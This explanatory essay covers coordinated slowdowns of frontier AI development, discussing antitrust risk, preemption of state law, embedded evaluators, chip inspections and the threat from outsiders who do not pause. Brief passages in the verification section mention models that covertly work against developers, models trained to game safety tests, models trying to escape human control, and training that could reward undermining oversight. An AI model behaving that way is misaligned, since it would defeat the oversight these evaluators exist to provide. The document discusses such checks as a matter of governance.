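A federal law could bind every American developer, but it could also remove the state laws that bind them now. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls a costly and inconsistent set of state rules. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress can override them, and the White House has asked it to do so. That plan was still a proposal in July 2026, according to AGORA's *White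 House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic has been circulating its own bill. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The Next Web described their objections in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The draft would not require the evaluators who test models to have a licence, which leaves Desai's question unanswered. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Developers and outside experts often can't tell whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, so the government would lose many of the cases where caution mattered most.

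The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. A broad override could cancel the penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Companies would then be free to break their own safety frameworks unless the federal law set its own penalty.

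## Does competition law allow rivals to agree to slow down?

Unlike a promise to a customer, a promise between rivals may itself be illegal. Any American developer can slow down on its own, but if several agree to slow down together, a court might treat them as a cartel, even if they acted out of real concern for safety.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would cover many ordinary business deals, so courts sort agreements into two groups. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output are usually illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without asking why the companies made them. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against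 their harms.

An agreement to pause looks like a limit on output. Suppose four developers each planned to release a better model in March but agree to wait until September. Customers wait six months longer for the better models, and no developer loses business to a rival that released in March. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about limits on televised college football, the Supreme Court wrote that output limits are ordinarily illegal per se "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

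In game theory, an agreement between AI developers to slow down is hard to distinguish from an agreement to fix prices. A price war, like an AI race, is a prisoner's dilemma, and competition law deliberately stops companies from escaping it. The public might benefit if AI developers escaped theirs, but their agreement would look much the same to a judge.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. If a pause reduced the value of 20 million subscriptions by $1 a month for a year, subscribers would lose $240 million and could claim $720 million.

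### Why a safety defence may fail

In the football case, the Supreme Court judged the limits on broadcasts under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, because teams have to agree on matters such as the size of the field or there would be no game to sell. It still struck the limits down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts may also hold back from the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. AI developers could fairly make that argument about an agreement to pause. It would be harder for them to argue that their product depends on such an agreement, because they already sell models without one.

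Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was too dangerous in their industry. AI developers would have to make a very similar argument to defend an agreement to slow down.

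In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks a court might be more lenient about a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people who never bought the product. But the engineers also warned of harm to the public, so that alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. A better distinction is that the engineers' ban covered simple projects as well as dangerous ones, while a pause could cover only models that failed a test and end once they were safe. Developers could also argue that shared tests make AI more reliable and therefore more useful to customers, a benefit of the kind courts are used to weighing.

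Developers defending a formal pause would probably have to persuade a court first to use the rule of reason and then to accept their justification. If they had an even chance at each step, they would win a quarter of the time.

### Three ways to arrange a pause

Suppose developer A's model fails a safety test. The legal risk to developer B if it also stops depends on why it stops.

Under voluntary pausing, B hears about the failure and decides alone whether to pause. This leaves B free to carry on, but it raises little legal concern, because section 1 applies only to agreements and courts have held that rivals don't violate it merely by reacting to one another.

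B might instead stop because an auditor tells it to. A and B would each sign a contract with the same auditor, but not with each other. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement, and an independent auditor with objective tests would strengthen the case for judging it under the rule of reason. However, A's failure would still halt B's work, so a court could treat the separate contracts as a single agreement between rivals. The same objection would probably apply if developers made their promises to a charity so that they couldn't release each other from them.

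The riskiest version is a formal agreement in which A and B promise each other to stop. Both commit to supplying less, which the per se rule prohibits.

OpenAI's 2018 charter falls between these designs. OpenAI could stop competing with a rival without anyone's agreement. But Felstead points out that the rival would presumably have to consent to OpenAI's help, and the two companies might then have an illegal agreement to restrict output.

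### When good design becomes evidence

A game theorist would advise developers to write down exactly what they will do, tell each other about failed tests, check compliance and punish cheats. A competition lawyer might well advise against this because, as Felstead observes, the features that make a pause work also help to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Rivals can explain similar behaviour as coincidence, but not a signed penalty clause. Notices about failed tests could add to the problem by revealing a company's plans for unreleased products.

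The risk of lawsuits could deter companies from signing. In the two-player game, each developer gets 3 if both keep the pledge and 1 if both rush. If each expected lawsuits over the pledge to reduce its payoff by more than 2, neither would sign.

The legal risk also weakens the penalty for cheating. If A cheated and B sued for the forfeit, A could argue that the pledge was illegal, and courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts. If a cheater has a 0.8 chance of being caught, the forfeit must exceed 1.25 to deter cheating when courts always enforce it, and 2.5 when they enforce it only half the time.

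### The subscribers' lawsuit

Developers can face a lawsuit even if they have signed no agreement. On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei published his plan for pacing AI, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, seeking to represent other subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow their progress, which would make subscriptions less valuable, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

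The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* rely on press reports and executives' public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They allege that the companies' deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer and his rivals' replies were the acceptance. They present Amodei's statement that some conversations between developers would need an antitrust waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. They use Sam Altman's reply that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption as proof of intent.

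The replies look like weak evidence of an agreement to slow down, since none contained a specific promise to do so. A later statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, may be more of a problem for the companies. He confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The legal significance of that work may depend largely on what they discussed.

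The subscribers have yet to prove any of this, but their lawsuit gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. If all four companies had publicly promised to delay their next models by three months, the subscribers would have a much stronger case.

### Does a slowdown need a waiver?

Amodei's plan called for shared limits on the pace of progress, which companies can't agree on without talking to one another. He wrote in September that it would help if the US government mediated talks between developers "or at least enable[d]" them. Officials wouldn't have to take part, but they would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but didn't think OpenAI needed to wait for them, or for an exemption, before starting work.

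Both can be right, because a lot of safety work doesn't involve an agreement to hold anything back. A company can admit evaluators or delay its own model without consulting its rivals. Some joint work also seems fairly safe legally. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for such work than the debate over a waiver suggests. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators, although they could also have been protecting trade secrets. By contrast, companies would have good reason to want legal protection before agreeing on a common limit to how fast they develop AI.

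Other companies may not want the largest developers to have a waiver from competition law. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" shouldn't be left in charge of making AI safe, according to The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026). A waiver would make this problem worse if it let the largest developers write rules in private that their smaller competitors had to follow. For example, a required test that cost $50 million would take 0.5% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, but 25% of the revenue of one with $200 million. Without a waiver, the smaller company could sue.

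American officials have been hostile too. In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He feared that the regulations would keep new competitors out, though he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. The Trump administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which described the exemption they wanted as broad, whereas the waiver in Amodei's essay is narrow. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose their own way to structure safety talks.

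### How the law could make room for a pause

The remedies differ in how much they would protect companies from private lawsuits like the subscribers' one.

| Remedy | Who would provide it | Would it stop a private lawsuit? |
|---|---|---|
| General guidance | Justice Department and FTC | No, though a court might find it persuasive |
| A review of one specific plan | Justice Department or FTC | No |
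| A wider law on joint research | Congress | No, but it could reduce the damages |
| A narrow exemption | Congress | Yes, for whatever it covers |
| A legal duty to pause | Congress | Largely, because companies wouldn't need an agreement |

The Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors from 2000 until December 2024, when they withdrew them as outdated. The guidelines included "safety zones" for projects unlikely to do harm. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so he may be more open to new guidelines than to an exemption. In the first half of 2026 the two agencies opened a joint public inquiry into the subject, and several respondents asked them to protect safety work by AI developers. Felstead wants any new guidelines to explain when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason.

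A developer can ask the Justice Department for a "business review" of a specific plan without waiting for general guidelines. The department then explains how it would apply the law to that plan. A review suits a pause with clear terms, but it wouldn't bind state attorneys general or subscribers.

Antitrust experts mostly prefer these modest remedies. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published experts' anonymous views on whether AI companies need special treatment. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought the *Professional Engineers* decision might stop agencies from weighing safety against competition, and feared that weighing safety would lead them to consider many other social and political goals too. That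 expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can withdraw guidance when the technology changes.

Congress could go further by amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. This law guarantees the rule of reason for qualifying joint research and limits plaintiffs to their actual losses. That limit would cut the $720 million claim in the earlier example to $240 million. The law excludes agreements that restrict output, but Felstead suggests extending it to those that reduce a demonstrated risk, as long as they are public, temporary and open to review.

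A full exemption could cover fewer activities. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies can exchange information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. A similar rule for AI could let developers warn each other about a failed test, but it wouldn't let them agree to stop work afterwards. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. According to the subscribers' complaint, Congress had still not enacted any exemption when they sued in September. In November, the Chamber's experts were still debating whether there should be one.

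The cleanest solution is a law that requires every frontier developer to pause when its models cross a set threshold. Developers could then all stop at once without making an agreement, because each would be obeying the law. A mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposed in November, would work the same way. Developers are free to ask for such a law, and even the plaintiffs in *Buist* say they don't object to that. In June, Felstead considered such a law the least likely remedy in the near term.

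### European law

European competition law creates a similar problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit production or technical development. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide sales for a breach.

Article 101 also exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefits, if the restrictions are necessary and leave enough competition. The EU is fairly generous to joint research on these grounds. But the benefits listed in its 2023 regulation on research agreements, which Felstead quotes, include better products and "a quicker launch". A pause would delay the launch, so developers would have to show that consumers gained enough from safer products to make up for the delay.

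The EU's AI Act avoids this difficulty because it puts a separate legal duty on each developer. If the Act requires two developers to hold back their models, they can both do so without any agreement between them.

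## How could developers check that the others comply?

A legal or contractual duty to hold back is worth little if nobody can tell whether a developer has obeyed it. The harder a promise is to check, the larger the forfeit for breaking it must be. The table lists promises roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Promise | What others could observe | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report | The report and its date | Weak reasoning and missing evidence |
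| Run a safety test | The method, records and results | Whether the model behaves the same way outside the test |
| Limit computing power | Chips, buildings and electricity use | What the chips are computing, and any undeclared chips |
| Limit automated AI research | Records of how staff use AI, and interviews with them | How much the AI speeds up their work |
| Slow overall progress | Release dates and the abilities of released models | Better models and methods that the company keeps to itself |

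Anyone can see whether a company published a report on time, but judging the report takes expertise and data. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and question framing.

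A test leaves records that an auditor can inspect, but the result may not hold in ordinary use. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on tests of whether their models behave as intended. It is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

Limits on automated research are harder still to check, because experts can disagree about the same evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a joint pause had depended on that threshold, the developers could have spent weeks arguing about whether the pause had begun.

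Developers have no agreed way to measure an overall slowdown. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing one stage of training to improve safety, as Cotra notes, but rivals couldn't tell from the announcements how much slower they were going. OpenAI's proposal to compare models by perplexity would help, and the company has since published figures for its own models over time. Rivals would still need someone to confirm that the figures were complete.

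### Assessors with a desk and a badge

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which assesses whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that some of the worst risks may appear while only the company is using a model, and that many depend on the company's procedures, such as how it responds to worrying behaviour.

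Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check whether a company keeps its commitments, and to help assess its models and how it trains them. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A resident supervisor can watch how a bank makes decisions instead of waiting for its accounts, and an embedded evaluator could likewise observe a training run in progress. But unless the law changed, Amodei's evaluators would need the developer's permission to stay, whereas bank supervisors have government authority to be there.

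### What Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed

Anthropic began carrying out its unilateral commitment within about a month. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and to hold no shares in the company they assess.

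Сизов (2026) writes in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can then tell readers whether it thinks the removal was justified.

METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable fear, but the rivals who most need reassurance can't examine the evidence and have to trust METR's judgement. That might be enough for a pledge between developers, because a rival needs to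 know whether Anthropic kept its word, not how its models work.

OpenAI took longer than Anthropic and offered less, although Altman had promised to match it. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these arrangements, and the table compares it with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

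| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months |
| **Access** | Roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| **Talking to staff** | Anthropic encourages staff to speak to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not approved in advance |
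| **Publishing** | Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so.

Transluce's terms are narrower. Its staff will have six weeks from early December with a handful of models and some of OpenAI's own tests. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that this is not comparable to employee-like access. It also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI adopted a wait like Anthropic's before using new models in research, an evaluator on these terms might discover that OpenAI had ignored the wait, but probably couldn't tell the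 public.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. He also noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning the pledge.

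Altman set no deadline, so OpenAI could still keep its word. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. But so far, a rival that matched Anthropic's openness because it believed OpenAI was doing the same would have been wrong about OpenAI.

### Are the evaluators independent enough?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside. He also thinks that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

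METR's record is some evidence against the charge about ties. It publicly criticised the reasoning in Anthropic's February report and disputed Anthropic's view of the July threshold. But neither finding forced Anthropic to stop anything, so they don't show how METR would behave if its verdict could set the company's work back by months.

The point about authority is harder to answer. A company could end the arrangement just when the evaluators were about to find a breach, so a pledge between rivals would have to treat ending it as a breach. A law could also give evaluators the right to stay. Amodei included embedded evaluators among the five principles for legislation that he proposed in November.

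Financial ties raise similar doubts. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire's position is more awkward. According to a report Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like a contract job.

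Even a completely independent evaluator would need something definite to check. Cotra worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers make specific claims about safety, which evaluators then try to confirm or refute. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four such claims, including that training didn't reward models for undermining oversight. Claims like these give rivals something more definite to pledge than a general promise to be safe, although Cotra's doubt about the measurements remains.

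METR now has agreements to assess models at both Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a step towards the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett describe, but neither company has agreed to stop if the other's model fails a test.

### Counting chips

Embedded evaluators can see only what a company lets them see, and a developer that stays out of an agreement won't invite them. Computing power is another source of evidence, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which someone has to buy, house and supply with electricity. Inspectors could compare sales records with the chips in each data centre, and electricity meter readings with the company's account of what it was running, much as scientists used air samples to check countries' reports under the Montreal Protocol.

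The number of chips sets a ceiling on what a company can train, since

total operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds.

Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a company uses 40% of that capacity. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which a developer can come under California's SB 53, would take 30,000 chips about 96 days. Even at full capacity, it would take 39 days. An inspector who had counted the chips could therefore rule out that the company had completed a run of that size in a month, without reading its code or seeing its models.

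Counting a company's chips doesn't show how it divides them between training new models, running experiments and serving customers. Inspectors would need records of that work, which companies regard as secret, or an embedded evaluator who could look at them. A limit on computing power also restricts companies less as methods improve. If better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given ability, a company at the limit can build a model that would once have required twice the limit.

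*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes large AI projects as fairly visible today because they need so many chips, but warns that this could change. It treats monitoring known data centres as an open research question. Checks on chips could work much better for a limit on large training runs than for a limit on automated research, where the important change may be in how a company uses the computers it already has.

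### Preparing to stop before deciding to

Inspections take time to set up. If governments needed a year to agree on rules, train inspectors and install equipment, a decision to stop would take effect a year late. A developer with a lead of a few months could finish the race in that time.

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore propose building the capacity to halt AI development in advance. Their "Off Switch" would combine the technical means to monitor development with the laws and institutions needed to restrict it. Governments would also need an emergency plan and a way to monitor computing power during a halt. Barnett and Scher want the world to use this capacity eventually, because they think the present course is likely to end in catastrophe. They think a halt might have to last for decades.

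A person can want the Off Switch without sharing that forecast. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. A company that might want to stop has a reason to want its rivals to be able to stop too. Inspections would also be useful for a slowdown, so developers could agree to them while disagreeing about how fast to go.

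This makes the Off Switch a good subject for an early commitment. A developer could promise to declare its chips and admit inspectors by a fixed date, and everyone could see whether it had. The developer would give up some secrecy but wouldn't have to slow down. The whole scheme is much more demanding. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that it would be difficult to implement and isn't a complete strategy, and their paper lists about 400 research questions rather than offering a design that governments could build from.

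### When the checks are wrong

Every method will miss some breaches and wrongly flag some developers that complied. Suppose a check catches 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of compliant developers, and every flagged developer pays a forfeit f. Against a careful rival, a developer expects 4 − 0.8f from rushing and 3 − 0.05f from being careful. Being careful is better when 0.75f is more than 1, so the forfeit must exceed about 1.33. The same threshold applies against a rival that rushes. At that size, a compliant developer expects to lose 0.05 × 1.33, or about 0.07, to false accusations.

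To deter a developer from breaking its pledge, the forfeit has to exceed g/(p − q), where g is the gain from rushing, p is the chance of catching a breach, and q is the chance of a false accusation.

| Breaches caught | False accusations | Gain from rushing | Smallest forfeit that deters | Expected cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 1 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 80% | 5% | 1 | 1.33 | 0.07 |
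| 80% | 5% | 7 | 9.33 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 30% | 1 | 5 | 1.50 |
| 40% | 30% | 1 | 10 | 3.00 |

A loss of 0.07 is trivial compared with the 2 points that each developer gains when both are careful instead of rushing. In the last row, false accusations wipe out the payoff of 3, so nobody would sign. A check that accuses nearly everyone catches nearly every cheat, but it doesn't deter cheating because complying doesn't protect a developer from being accused.

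A low error rate can still produce many false accusations. Suppose developers cheat in 10 of every 100 periods that inspectors check. If the inspectors catch 8 of the 10 breaches and make false accusations in 5% of the 90 honest periods, or 4.5 on average, then 36% of their accusations are wrong. If they check every month and their errors are independent, an honest developer has a 46% chance of at least one false accusation in a year.

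An accusation should therefore open an inquiry rather than trigger the penalty automatically. This matters most if the penalty is a permanent return to racing, as in the repeated game. If that penalty were automatic and two honest developers were each checked monthly, with a 5% chance of a false accusation per check, their agreement would last about ten months on average.

Suppose an appeal clears 80% of compliant developers and mistakenly clears 10% of cheats. The overall chance of punishment becomes 1% for a compliant developer and 72% for a cheat. The forfeit has to rise slightly, to about 1.41, but a compliant developer's expected loss falls from 0.07 to 0.014.

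The judges can't belong to the accused company. Transluce can take disagreements about its pilot to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That process may work for a dispute over access, but no rival would accept the committee's ruling on whether OpenAI had cheated. The forfeit shouldn't go to the accuser, who would then profit from false alarms. An outside panel would need to see the evidence that companies remove from public reports, and it would help if a second evaluator could repeat the test. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that repeatable tests and expert evaluators matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

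The panel would also have to be quick, because a ruling that took six months could arrive after the race was over. The panel could order the accused developer to stop the disputed work in the meantime, but a developer that was innocent could not recover the lost weeks. Since money is easier to return, a pledge could require the forfeit to go into escrow as soon as inspectors made an accusation, limit any emergency stop to a week or two, and require a refund with interest if the panel found no breach.

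## When could an early commitment do harm?

Even a promise that inspectors can check and a court will enforce may make things worse. It could hold back careful developers while others overtake them, lock in a bad rule, start a race to commit first, or protect the companies that wrote the promise.

### Could outsiders overtake the developers that slow down?

An outsider is a developer or country that hasn't joined an agreement. According to Berkowitz, Amodei wrote in September that pacing "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes", especially China.

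Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and Chinese developers carry on at full speed.

| American pace | Time until Chinese developers catch up | Total delay by then |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 9 months | 9 months |
| Half speed | 18 months | 9 months |
| 80% of full speed | 45 months | 9 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer, but none of them buys more than nine months unless the Americans are willing to fall behind.

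The actual lead may be shorter. Western experts generally put it at around six months (Volz and Metz 2026, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*), and a senior fellow at Johns Hopkins University called it "narrow and fragile" (Chan and Castillo 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI*). But *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed 2026) reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of American limits on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

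These figures are a problem for Amodei's plan. He wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If the lead is six to nine months, democracies can't gain that much time by themselves. In November he proposed a shorter wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would cause a delay of two to five months, which would just fit inside a six-month lead.

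#### The dare to go first

David Sacks used the lead argument against pacing, then dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. The dare makes sense as a test of sincerity, even though a company that took it would help the Chinese developers he was worried about. If the companies really believed that disaster was months away, they would slow down whatever the government did.

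The best answer is that a company acting alone can pause for much less time than the leading American developers could together. They are so close that if one stopped for four months, an American rival would probably overtake it long before a Chinese one caught up. If they all slowed together, they could use the whole national lead. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model is a partial response to Sacks. It would use up less than a sixth of a nine-month lead over China, but a far larger share of any lead over OpenAI.

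#### Is the lead the right thing to measure?

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China. As AI takes over more of the research, extra computing power means more AI researchers and more experiments running at once. A country with more computing power could therefore slow down and later rebuild its lead.

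This is the strongest reply to the lead argument, but it depends on computing power mattering more in future than it does now. So far, a nine-to-one advantage has come with a lead of only about six months. Parrack also considers that China might pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. If three American companies split their country's total equally, each would have only three times as much as a pooled Chinese project.

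Copying could also raise the limit. Suppose half of Chinese progress depends on learning from American models, though nobody knows the true share. If American developers drop to half speed, Chinese developers drop to 75%, so a nine-month lead lasts 36 months and the total delay doubles to 18 months.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what leading means, in which capabilities and for how long. He doubts that a slightly better model would bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

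#### Bringing outsiders in

An exit clause can limit the danger. If signatories start nine months ahead and may resume full speed once an outsider comes within three months, they can give up as much as six months of their lead and still be ahead. But they would need a reliable way to measure the gap, and a signatory that wanted to leave would have a reason to exaggerate an outsider's progress.

Persuading outsiders to join would achieve more, but there are many of them. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American leaders with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. If only DeepSeek signed a pledge, many others would still be free to race, so the Chinese government would probably have to be involved.

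Some outsiders also distrust the companies asking for restraint. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Liu expects AI to match his specialist programming within a year, but he keeps working on it because other companies would build the same thing if he stopped, which is prisoner's dilemma reasoning. He also doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone, so a pledge that kept them ahead would offer him little.

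Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to win a deal that slows both countries. Anthropic argued in May for tighter chip controls and action against distillation. According to HODL FM, the company expected these measures to produce a lead of 12 to 24 months and improve the prospects for cooperation on safety, because a clear gap would reduce competitive pressure.

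IFP, an American think tank, recommends gentler first steps. The two governments would use their existing talks on AI to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities, and prepare ways to verify compliance. They have already moved towards a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November.

#### Paying with discoveries

Stafford and Trager's 2022 draft takes its name from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons. In the draft's model, a leading country and a laggard each decide every period whether to do research. Research costs 1 and may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that hurts both countries.

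A country that has a discovery receives a fixed benefit in every later period, or half that benefit if both countries have it. Any discovery could turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on, the winner receives a benefit every period and the loser suffers a loss.

Under the proposed deal, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard does any research, the deal ends and they go back to competing. While it lasts, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets discoveries without doing research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

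In one example, the payoffs are 0.9 per period for each discovery, 1 per period for winning and −4 for losing. Research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI.

| Gap in discoveries | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would keep the deal | Would break it | Race |
| 2 | Would keep the deal | Would keep the deal | Deal |
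| 3 or more | Would break it | Would keep the deal | Race |

A laggard that is only one discovery behind prefers to keep racing. A leader that is three ahead has little to fear from a race, and sharing a discovery cuts its income from that discovery from 0.9 to 0.45 per period. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large for sharing to happen. High stakes encourage sharing. If losing carried a penalty of 1 instead of 4, the leader would refuse to share at any gap.

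This result challenges Anthropic's hope that a longer lead would make cooperation easier. In the same model, a large gap prevents a race when ordinary discoveries are worth little, because a developer that is far behind gives up or willingly accepts a deal. But ordinary AI is already valuable enough that developers who are far behind keep competing.

Because sharing discoveries keeps the gap between the leader and the laggard steady, it can work in some cases where an agreement based on cash payments would break down. It can also work with some secrecy. Even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research, the laggard may gain too little from cheating when transformative AI is far off or accidents would be very harmful. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand one over on a fixed schedule. But after a run of bad luck the leader might have nothing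 new to share, and the laggard couldn't tell whether the leader was cheating.

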